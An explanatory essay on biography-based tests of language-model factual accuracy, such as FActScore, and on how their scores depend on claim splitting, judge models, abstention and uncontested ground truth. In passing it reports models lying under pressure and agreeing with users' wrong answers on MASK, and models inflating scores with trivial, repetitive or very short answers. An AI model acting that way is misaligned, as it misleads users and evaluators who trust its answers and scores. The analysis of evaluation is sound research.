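# Biographies as a test of factual accuracy in language models, and the assumption of uncontested ground truth

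## How the accuracy of a long answer is scored

Biography tests measure how often a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes accurate statements. The tester asks the model for a biography of a notable person, in practice someone with a Wikipedia article, and checks the answer against Wikipedia or the web. Researchers use these tests to compare models and evaluate ways to make them more accurate, and AI companies have published test results alongside new models.

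All of this assumes a ground truth, a set of answers that the test treats as correct. That assumption seems safe enough for a birth date or a university degree, but less safe for other parts of a life, and even less safe for subjects such as religion or political movements. How far anyone can trust a biography score as a guide to accuracy on other subjects depends partly on how the tester arrives at the score.

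### Why one mark is not enough

A single mark is enough for a one-word quiz answer but not very useful for a biography of several paragraphs. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), whose paper *FACTSCORE* introduced the best-known biography test, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote about a person. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of those pieces and not others. Marking such a sentence simply true or false would ignore either its errors or what the model got right. Min and colleagues rejected a "partly supported" label because it would be subjective and annotators would be likely to disagree on when to use it.

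Marking the whole answer as either right or wrong is harsher still. If a model gets each statement right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with 35 statements, about the length of ChatGPT's biographies in that study, is free of error only about half the time (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). A model that gets each statement right 90% of the time produces an error-free answer about once in 40 attempts. Much below that, every model scores close to zero, and the score no longer distinguishes a mediocre model from a terrible one.

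All-or-nothing scoring is still useful to a reader who wants to know how often answers are completely reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports whether an answer contains any error, using conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use. All-or-nothing scoring does not show how much of a faulty answer is wrong.

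### The four steps

A long answer is usually scored piece by piece. Min and colleagues first prompted the model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and accepted whatever answer it gave.

Next, the tester splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. Min and colleagues call them "atomic facts". A language model usually does the splitting, and does it faithfully. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three others.

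An answer can be split faithfully into claims at different levels of detail. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the example of an earlier method that produced four claims about one building: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. The same evidence about Longwood House therefore counts several times. VERISCORE extracts only statements that evidence could plausibly settle, and skips advice, opinion and figures of speech. Even so, when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran it twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. This variation affects any score that divides by the number of claims.

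The third step is to find text to check the claims against. The choice of evidence source can change the score considerably. Min and colleagues retrieved passages from the person's English Wikipedia page. Song and colleagues searched Google for each claim and kept up to ten results.

Last, each claim is judged supported if the evidence source backs it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unverifiable if the source does neither. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if every part of it is backed, and as contradicted if any part conflicts with the source. Their annotators checked 320 claims, from biographies and several other kinds of answer, against Google results. They found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. Another 40% had some part that the results neither backed nor contradicted, and for the remaining 2.2% some results backed the claim while others conflicted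 with it. Contradiction is presumably so rare because reference works seldom list what did not happen.

Song and colleagues found so few contradictions that they merged every verdict other than "supported" into one category. Others keep three verdicts. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took the biography prompts from FActScore and had its o3 model list the relevant claims in each answer. The same model then browsed the web and marked the claims, ten at a time, as true, false or unsure.

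### A worked example

In an invented example, a model is asked for a biography of the marine biologist Ada Renholm, and an encyclopedia article about her is the evidence source. The model writes, "Ada Renholm was born in Bergen in 1931. She was a marine biologist who took her doctorate in 1962, and she played the cello in an amateur orchestra." These two sentences contain five claims.

| Claim | Text in the encyclopedia article | Verdict |
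|---|---|---|
| Renholm was born in Bergen | "born in Bergen" | Supported |
| Renholm was born in 1931 | "4 March 1931" | Supported |
| Renholm was a marine biologist | "Norwegian marine biologist" | Supported |
| Renholm took her doctorate in 1962 | "received her doctorate in 1958" | Contradicted |
| Renholm played the cello in an amateur orchestra | Nothing about music | Unverifiable |

The support rate is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims in the answer. Against this encyclopedia article, it is 3/5, or 60%. Precision, in the sense that excludes unverifiable claims, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims, which is 3/4, or 75%. Many papers, including *FActScore*, call the first fraction "factual precision", but *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) uses "precision" only for the second. *LLMpedia*'s usage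 is handier because it gives each fraction its own name.

A simple identity links the two:

support rate = precision × share of claims that the evidence source can settle

For Renholm, the support rate (3/5) equals precision (3/4) times the share of claims that can be verified (4/5). The support rate therefore cannot exceed precision, and the gap between them grows with the unverifiable share. If the model had added five more unverifiable claims like the one about the cello, the support rate would have fallen to 3/10 and precision would have stayed at 3/4.

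Which fraction to prefer depends on how one interprets an unverifiable claim. If the model made up the orchestra, precision is misleading because it leaves the invention out. But if Renholm really did play the cello, the support rate counts a true statement against the model only because it is obscure. An "error rate" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the one claim in five that conflicts with the article or the two in five that lack support. Both fractions give every claim equal weight, so the cello counts as much as the doctorate.

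The gap can be wide with real models. Saeed and Razniewski had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples of them. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported by Wikipedia, 30.5% were unverifiable and 1.2% were contradicted. Precision is about 98% if the unverifiable claims are left out and 68.4% if they are included.

### What a short answer hides

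Neither fraction measures what an answer omits. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England whose individual claims are accurate. It mentions that Mary lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen.

Recall measures this by taking the facts that belong in an answer and calculating the share that the answer includes. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, list reference facts from retrieved pages and check which ones the answer covers. If the article on Renholm held twelve facts worth including, the answer above would have a recall of 3/12, or 25%. All six models tested in the paper had a higher support rate than recall on biographies, which were checked against Wikipedia. On prompts about wider topics, checked against Google results, three of the six had higher recall than support rate.

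A method that takes less work uses a target number of supported claims instead of the list. Song and colleagues set the target at the median number of claims across all the models under test, divide a model's number of supported claims by it, and cap the result at 1. With a target of 20, Renholm's biography has a recall of 3/20, or 15%. Recall is commonly combined with the support rate in a harmonic mean, which for this biography, with its support rate of 60%, is 24%. A weakness of this method is that a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could move the combined score by more than 10 points for identical answers.

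A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Min and colleagues filter out abstentions before computing their score, so abstaining doesn't lower it. Excluding abstentions can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Over all questions, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but over the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by 46% to 24%.

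Saying little affects the score much as refusing does. The first claims in a biography, such as nationality and profession, tend to be the safest, and Min and colleagues found that support falls off later in the text. A model that stops early therefore leaves out the claims least likely to be supported. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they retrained one small model with five published methods for improving accuracy. One method shortened the biographies to an average of 0.6 claims and had the highest support rate against web search results, 37.4%. The model before retraining had a support rate of 35.1% with 27.6 claims per biography. The same method reduced recall from 47.2% to 1.9%.

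Long answers can also get inflated scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily pass 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. They propose discarding repeated and uninformative claims before counting. Min and colleagues simply advise publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the support rate, which is hard to interpret without them.

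### Who gives the verdict

Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model that wrote it. Testers therefore tend to use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the evidence supports a claim.

Judge models also make mistakes. One that Min and colleagues tried accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though it was given passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as a Canadian architect. They attributed this to a learned association between names and nationalities. A judge model did better overall on 300 claims in the study by Amatya and colleagues. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently and agreed on 78%, and the judge matched their consensus on 84%. Where the two people agreed, the judge was right about 97% of the claims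 it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its support rates are probably too low.

OpenAI got a lower figure on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where its judge and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, the company concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the human checkers did. This finding favors the judge, but it also makes the human labels a less reliable standard than the percentage suggests.

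All these checks assume that each claim has a correct verdict, which a careful reader with the right page would find. That is a reasonable assumption for the date of Renholm's doctorate, since there is only one date, a reference work can print it, and nobody has a reason to dispute it. It is harder to accept for an example from Song and colleagues, the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct instead of political disagreement. They use it to show that some claims lose their meaning when split into smaller ones, but two well-read historians might also disagree about it, each with sources to cite. A judge model would still return a verdict, which would count as much toward the support rate as the verdict on a birth date. Whether such verdicts are meaningful therefore depends on the subject.

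## Why biographies became the test case

Biographies became the standard material for testing factual accuracy largely because researchers expected few disputes over the verdicts. Min and colleagues made that argument when they introduced FActScore in 2023, and they stated the assumptions the score depends on. Other research groups turned to biographies at about the same time for their own reasons. AI companies later adopted the test or built similar ones.

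### The argument for biographies

Min and colleagues ask whether a claim is supported by a source that the model's users consider trustworthy, rather than whether it is true in itself. They write that earlier work often assumed a single global truth. Their approach comes from fact verification, where researchers check written claims against collections of documents and fairly often find that the documents conflict. Under this definition, Wikipedia could support 60% of the claims in a biography and a newspaper archive 75%, and both figures would be correct.

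The score takes two steps to compute. For a single answer y, with a list of claims A_y and an evidence source C, it is

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ I[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A_y

Here |A_y| is the number of claims, and I[…] equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. This is simply the support rate of one answer. The score of a model M on a set of prompts X is the average

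FActScore(M) = E[ f(M_x) | M responds to x ], taken over the prompts x in X

where M_x is the model's answer to prompt x. The condition after the bar removes the prompts on which the model abstains.

The second step averages over answers rather than claims, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 claims, all supported, and another with 40 claims, half of them supported. Its FActScore is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, although only 30 of its 50 claims (60%) are supported.

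Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Nobody can reasonably debate whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with each other.

The formula needs claims that careful readers would agree on and sources that don't conflict. The indicator I[…] can only be 1 or 0, so it cannot represent disagreement about a claim. And if one Wikipedia page dates a doctorate to 1958 and another to 1962, the verdict depends on which page the checker opens.

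They argue that people's lives, as told by Wikipedia, come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Biographies are objective and specific, in their view, because they consist of statements a reader can look up, such as "took her doctorate in 1958", rather than opinions or vague generalities. They therefore expect no debate over whether the source supports a statement. They also expect the source not to contradict itself, because Wikipedia covers people well and is "reasonably self-consistent". They add that biographies let a tester vary nationality, profession and fame while keeping the prompt the same.

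They give no such argument for equal importance. They take the equal weights from earlier work, and biographies seem no better suited to equal weighting than any other subject.

The argument about objectivity also has a weak point. The tester supplies only a name, and nothing in "Tell me a bio of" stops a model from describing the person's legacy or character. Min and colleagues evidently expected this, because they gave their annotators rules for such claims. If a biography called *Parasite* an actor's breakthrough, annotators were to accept the claim as long as the film was at least one of the important ones in that career. They were to reject a remark about a "friendly and down-to-earth personality" unless Wikipedia had something similar, and to reject half-truths, such as the claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced, unless the text went on to mention that they remarried.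 Some of the apparent objectivity of biographies therefore comes from these rules. Any annotation project needs rules, so this isn't a flaw in the study, but another team could write different ones and get a different score from the same text.

Min and colleagues write in their limitations section that FActScore does not apply when facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable", or when texts within the evidence source frequently conflict. They thought it could extend to recent events, with news articles as the source, and to scientific findings, with the research literature. They tried only one such extension, using ten prompts that asked ChatGPT to summarize papers on language processing and checking the answers against an archive of papers in that field. Their own checking gave a support rate of 66.2% and the automatic version gave 73.6%, a gap similar to some of those they had found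 for biographies. They acknowledge that ten prompts are very few. The trial is some evidence that the method works outside biographies, but it has no bearing on contested claims, because a summary can be checked against the paper itself and so is about as settled a subject as a biography.

### The 2023 study

For the main study, Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They spread the sample evenly over 20 categories, which combined five levels of fame with four regions. Three commercial systems wrote a biography of each person. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT relied on what they had learned in training, while PerplexityAI could search the web.

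Freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test then checked every claim against English Wikipedia. For a tenth of the data, two people checked each text independently.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | Support rate against English Wikipedia | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 96% |
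| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 88% |

The high agreement rates are the study's best evidence that verdicts on biographies are mostly beyond debate, though most of the disagreements that Min and colleagues examined came from claims open to interpretation. Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, the system with the highest support rate, possibly because it often copied passages from web pages, including opinions, while InstructGPT produced simple statements that were often clearly wrong.

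Claims that annotators marked as irrelevant lower a model's score as much as errors do, because they stay in the denominator. A claim could be irrelevant because it had nothing to do with the person or because it elaborated on an earlier mistake. For instance, if a biography wrongly puts a singer in a television series, the further claim that the series is a television series no longer matters. Without the irrelevant claims, InstructGPT's support rate would be roughly 49%, ChatGPT's 65% and PerplexityAI's 85%. PerplexityAI's rate would rise the most because about a quarter of its biographies contained stray material from search results, compared with about 1% for the other two.

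Even so, PerplexityAI's score surprised Min and colleagues, because it could have reached 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. They sorted 30 of its unsupported claims by cause. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but the date in Wikipedia is November 2020. Seven more errors could be found only by reading whole pages, usually because a page didn't mention a film role or donation that it would have mentioned if the claim were true. Three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

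The remaining five claims were subjective. For example, PerplexityAI had stated a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact. Biographies were supposed to be free of such claims. The sample of 30 is small and includes only claims that failed, so it can't establish how common subjective claims are overall, but it shows that a search-based system can pick them up from its sources.

PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help readers tell which claims to trust.

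### Fame and accuracy

The study's most influential finding is probably that accuracy depends heavily on how well known the person is. Min and colleagues measured fame by how often the person appears in the kind of text that models learn from or how many views the person's Wikipedia page gets, whichever number is larger. They classed people with a count below 100 as "very rare" and people with a count of 100,000 or more as "very frequent". ChatGPT's support rate against Wikipedia fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

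The usual explanation is that a model learns a fact more reliably the more often the fact appears in its training data. But the support rate of PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, also fell by half from the most famous subjects to the most obscure. Earlier studies of short factual questions had found that models with access to retrieved text did about as well on obscure subjects as on famous ones. Writing a whole biography evidently leaves more room for error than answering one question, even when the system can look things up.

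A biography score depends on the people chosen for the test as well as on the model. ChatGPT's 58.3% is an average over a mix of people that Min and colleagues chose, with equal numbers from each category. A tester who correctly scored the same model on celebrities alone would have reported about 80%, and one who used only obscure people would have reported about 16%. Two scores are therefore comparable only if their lists of people are similar.

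### The automatic version

To test more models without paying annotators, Min and colleagues had a judge model read up to five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and decide whether each claim was true. They recommended two versions. One used ChatGPT as the judge. The other combined a small model based on Meta's Llama with a statistical check of how well the claim's words fit the passages, and accepted a claim only if it passed both the model and the check.

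The reported error of less than 2% means that the automatic support rate came within two percentage points of the human one, but only if the tester picks the better judge for each system. With Llama as the judge, the rate was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. A small error in the overall rate can also hide many wrong verdicts on individual claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than Llama, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, so its support rates came out too high.

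Min and colleagues then ran the automatic version on 500 new people. They tested biographies from 12 models and, for comparison, from human writers. Checking all 6,500 texts by hand would have cost $26,000. The human biographies scored well above every model's. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had about the same support rate as ChatGPT, but it abstained less often and wrote 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. Within a family of models, the larger ones scored higher.

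Later researchers and companies mostly mean this 500-person version when they refer to FActScore. It was easy to adopt because Min and colleagues released it as a free software package, and within four months other researchers were using it to evaluate new models. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it with freely available models, using Olmo to split answers into claims and Google's Gemma to judge them. They used the same biographies to score ten of the original models again. The table gives their results for five of the ten, next to those from the two original versions.

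| Model that wrote the biographies | ChatGPT as judge | Llama-based judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

The models rank in almost the same order in every column, and Lage and Ostermann found a correlation above 0.99 between their scores and each of the original sets. But the same GPT-4 biographies, checked against the same encyclopedia, have a support rate of 73%, 60% or 50%, depending on which models do the splitting and judging. The test is therefore much better at ranking models than at measuring what share of a model's statements has support. The ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two models, but an argument that depends on the support rate itself, such as the upper-bound inference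 from biographies to contested subjects, needs the same judge for both.

### Other researchers who chose people

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had used biographies in *SelfCheckGPT* two months before Min and colleagues published, but for a different purpose. They wanted to detect hallucinations, statements that a model makes up, without consulting any outside source. Their method is to ask the model the same question many times. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well and differ if it is making something up.

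To test this, Manakul and colleagues needed texts with the errors already marked. No standard collection existed, so they made one. They picked 238 subjects from WikiBio, an older dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies, had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found that 27% of the sentences were accurate, 33% had minor inaccuracies and 40% had major ones. Using 20 further samples to check each passage, the method detected false sentences more reliably than methods based on the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own words.

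They thus used biographies mainly for convenience, because the names and reference texts were already available. They drew only from the longest fifth of the entries to avoid very obscure subjects, which makes their sample easier than that of Min and colleagues. They also listed the focus on individuals as a limitation.

The SelfCheckGPT paper used a label for partly correct statements, "minor inaccurate", which Min and colleagues did not have. Agreement between annotators was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 with all three categories and 0.75 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were merged. Annotators found it easier to agree that a sentence contained an error than to agree on how bad the error was.

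The 238 passages then became a benchmark. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) uses them alongside a second set built on competition mathematics problems. One version of the SelfCheckGPT method, when ranking whole passages by accuracy, scored 74 on the biographies and only 5 on the mathematics. The gap may have more to do with mathematics than with biographies, since a model can repeat the same wrong calculation every time. Even so, a method that works on biographies may not work elsewhere.

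*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests a method in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The researchers chose biographies because, in early trials, models invented many facts when writing them, often wrong institutions and dates. The copies also tended to invent different facts, which made biographies a good showcase for the method, since debate can remove the facts on which the copies disagree.

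Du and colleagues compiled bullet-point reference biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. A single model scored 66.0%, a model that reviewed its own answer scored 68.3%, and three copies that debated for two rounds scored 73.8%. These scores measure how well the model's biography agrees with the items on the reference list, not what share of the model's own claims are supported, so an invented detail that conflicts with nothing on the list presumably doesn't lower the score.

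This set is still in use. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write biographies of the same 524 people to test a cheaper way of estimating accuracy scores. For ground truth, they took the majority of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing earlier evidence that this kind of vote agrees with human annotators more than 95% of the time. The model was therefore judging its own biographies. This is less circular than it sounds, because it had the reference facts to hand, but the method would be hard to justify on a subject where those facts were in dispute.

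Farquhar and colleagues built a smaller set, FactualBio, for their 2024 work on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly, and a high value suggests that the model is making things up. The set contains 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. The researchers looked for people notable enough to have a Wikipedia page but without extensive coverage. This is sensible for a test of error detection, because a strong model makes few mistakes about celebrities.

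In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) sought settled facts in his own life. He asked 29 models about himself and marked their errors from personal knowledge, which he calls perfect ground truth. This avoids the gaps in Wikipedia, but other people cannot check most of his verdicts, memory is fallible, and the test covers only one person, a software researcher.

Researchers had at least four reasons for using biographies: the answers seemed beyond dispute, the reference texts were free, the models made many mistakes, and in one case the tester knew the subject personally. These are good reasons for choosing a test on which errors are common and easy to confirm, but they don't show that biographies resemble the other things people ask a model about. Min and colleagues call writing biographies a "fairly easy" task, and use this to argue that models were further from human performance than some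 had claimed.

### How AI companies used the test

AI companies also used questions about people to show that a new model makes fewer things up than the one before, but the results did not always support this. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) compared two new models, o3 and o4-mini, with the older o1 on PersonQA, its own set of questions and publicly available facts about people. It reported the results in the new models' system card, the document on safety and testing that accompanies a new model. PersonQA's questions have definite answers, so a tester does not have to split a long text into claims.

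OpenAI gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. It doesn't state the denominators, but the figures make sense if both rates are shares of all the questions. The remainder would then be questions on which the model gave no definite answer. The last column below is calculated by division on that assumption.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
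|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

o3 had the highest accuracy of the three models, but it was also wrong twice as often as o1. As OpenAI explains, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. It gave definite answers to an extra 29% of the questions compared with o1, which on net added 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. The extra answers were wrong more often than right, as one would expect if o1 had been abstaining on the questions it was least likely to get right.

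Whether o1 or o3 is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, o1 leads by 31 points to 26. The two tie when the penalty is about 0.7 times the gain, and o3 leads when it is smaller. OpenAI expected o4-mini's poor result because smaller models have less world knowledge, but wrote that the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

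OpenAI used the FActScore prompts to test GPT-5 a few months later, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did something similar with its new model in November 2025. xAI's announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes FActScore as a public benchmark of 500 biography questions. xAI tested the fast version of the model, which answers without reasoning first, and gave it web search. VentureBeat reported that the error rate fell from 9.89% for the earlier Grok 4 Fast to 2.97% for Grok 4.1 on biographies, and from 12.09% to 4.22% on a sample of real questions from Grok's users.

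VentureBeat described this as a score of 2.97% on FActScore, which would be very poor by the original definition, where higher is better. xAI had instead reported the share of claims with major or minor errors, averaged over answers, so lower is better. Subtracting that figure from 100% doesn't recover the original measure, because FActScore counts unverifiable claims as failures and xAI did not say in the announcement whether it did the same. It also did not give the abstention rate or the average number of claims.

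Web search also changes what the test measures. When InstructGPT wrote about an obscure politician in 2023, its score reflected what it had retained from training. A model with web search can open the person's Wikipedia page, so its score mostly reflects whether it finds the right page and copies it accurately. That ability is useful, and testing it is closer to how people now use these systems, but an error rate of 3% with search does not show that a model has learned more about people than earlier models did.

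A lower error rate on biographies also doesn't make a model more honest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day, has no biography test, but it reports results on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a user pressures it to lie. Grok 4 did so on 43% of the questions, the fast version of Grok 4.1 on 46% and the reasoning version on 49%. On a separate test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time, compared with 23% for the fast version of Grok 4.1 and 19% for the reasoning version. The biography results compare Grok 4.1 with a different older model, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, by xAI's own figures, Grok 4.1 made fewer mistakes about people than one older model and contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure more often than another.

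### What companies test in 2026

By the second half of 2026, OpenAI's system cards no longer relied on biographies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses three sets of prompts. The main set represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second contains conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access checks the answers for errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, had error rates roughly 60% lower than those of the model it replaced.

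In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI keeps only the conversations that users had flagged. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the mistake the user complained about. The second measure is narrow, but it has an advantage over a biography score because the tester knows in advance which statement to look for.

OpenAI says it picks prompts on which its models are likely to fail, because these give a sensitive signal of progress. Du and colleagues chose biographies in 2023 for much the same reason, which probably no longer applies. If a fast model with web search makes errors in only 3% of its claims about people, the next model has little room to do better, and much of any measured difference between the two may come from the judge's mistakes.

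Other tests introduced since then are also broader than biographies, or measure something else. Google's FACTS Leaderboard combines four kinds of factual accuracy, including whether a model's answers stick to a document the user provides. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* contrasts it with older tests such as FActScore, which covered narrow parts of the problem, and reports that even the best models got about one fact in three wrong. That is far worse than any result on recent biography tests, though the leaderboard's tasks are also much harder.

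AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model invents an answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The Decoder reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 avoided inventing answers 78% of the time, then a record. A model gains nothing on this measure by guessing, so it addresses the problem that PersonQA exposed in o3.

Anthropic appears to have used a similar mix for its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the model's system card, the company used a revised version of the SimpleQA question set, questions with false premises, AA-Omniscience and a multilingual test drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model answered 12.1% of the multilingual questions incorrectly and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. Wikipedia remains a common source of ground truth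 even when the questions are no longer about people.

Academic researchers have been slower to move on from biographies. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., June 2026) uses biographies from the FActScore line of work as one of its two main case studies, with mathematics as the other. The method is meant to provide a statistical guarantee that a model's answers contain false claims no more often than a limit the user sets. This requires many answers whose claims can each be labeled true or false, and biographies are still an easy source of them. The comparison with mathematics is also useful because one false claim in a biography often leaves the rest intact, while one false step in a proof can invalidate everything after it.

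Newer company tests apply the same form of verdict to other subjects. In OpenAI's August evaluation, the judge model looks for factual errors in answers to medical, legal and financial questions, much as an earlier judge did with biographies. Min and colleagues argued that support is not debatable when biographies are checked against Wikipedia, and they excluded debatable subjects. Their argument does not cover questions about the best treatment for a disease when specialists disagree, or about how a court would read an ambiguous law. Some of the medical, legal and financial prompts surely have settled answers, but treating all of them that way would need a separate justification.

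## Supported by a source is not the same as true

A model can get a low support rate because it made many false claims, because the evidence source doesn't mention its true claims, or because the judge model wrongly rejects claims that the source supports. The score alone doesn't show which. All three are common, and the last two can easily change the score by more than the differences researchers are trying to measure.

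### Silence and contradiction

Researchers draw the line between contradicted and unverifiable claims in different places. Saeed and Razniewski instruct their judge model that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, so a claim that the source doesn't address always counts as unverifiable. Their software also changes a "contradicted" verdict to "unverifiable" if the judge explained it with a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the "contradicted" verdicts.

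FActScore uses one label, "not supported", both for claims that the source contradicts and for claims that it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues sorted PerplexityAI's errors by cause, they counted some of the unmentioned claims as contradicted. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. They concluded that this was false because Wikipedia's page on Faye doesn't mention the film and its page on the film doesn't mention Faye.

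Either rule can be right, depending on how likely the source would be to mention the claim if it were true. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true), Bayes' theorem gives

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if false) / P(silence if true)

A source almost never mentions things that didn't happen, so if a claim is false, the probability that the source omits it is close to 1. Suppose Wikipedia lists nine in ten of an actor's notable films. If it omits a film, the odds that the claim is false are multiplied by about 10. If it mentions only one in twenty of an actor's donations to charity, omitting a donation multiplies the odds by about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. Min and colleagues also counted as an error the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because his page doesn't mention it. That verdict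 is much harder to defend than the one about *Cleopatra*.

### How many unsupported claims are true?

Min and colleagues knew that FActScore might penalize a model for true claims that Wikipedia leaves out, especially about obscure people. To see how often this happens, they took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people in the two least famous groups they tested, and searched the web for evidence. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut*, which they found on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. They concluded that Wikipedia has most of the important information found elsewhere.

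Three out of 30 is 10%, but with a sample this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If Wikipedia supports 20 of every 100 claims about an obscure person, the web might support anywhere from 2 to 21 of the other 80, and 21 would roughly double the support rate. The check also can't confirm true claims that nobody has put online.

The 10% figure also wouldn't apply to a better model. In 2023, ChatGPT invented many claims about obscure people, so most of its unsupported claims were probably false. As a model invents less, true claims that Wikipedia omits should make up a larger share of its unsupported claims.

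### When the judge is wrong

An automatic fact-checker can answer "not enough information" because its judge made a mistake, even when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced evidence through one such system to find where it went wrong. They used 293 short claims from existing fact-checking datasets, a small open model as the judge, and small collections of passages in which the right evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of them the judge had been given the complete evidence.

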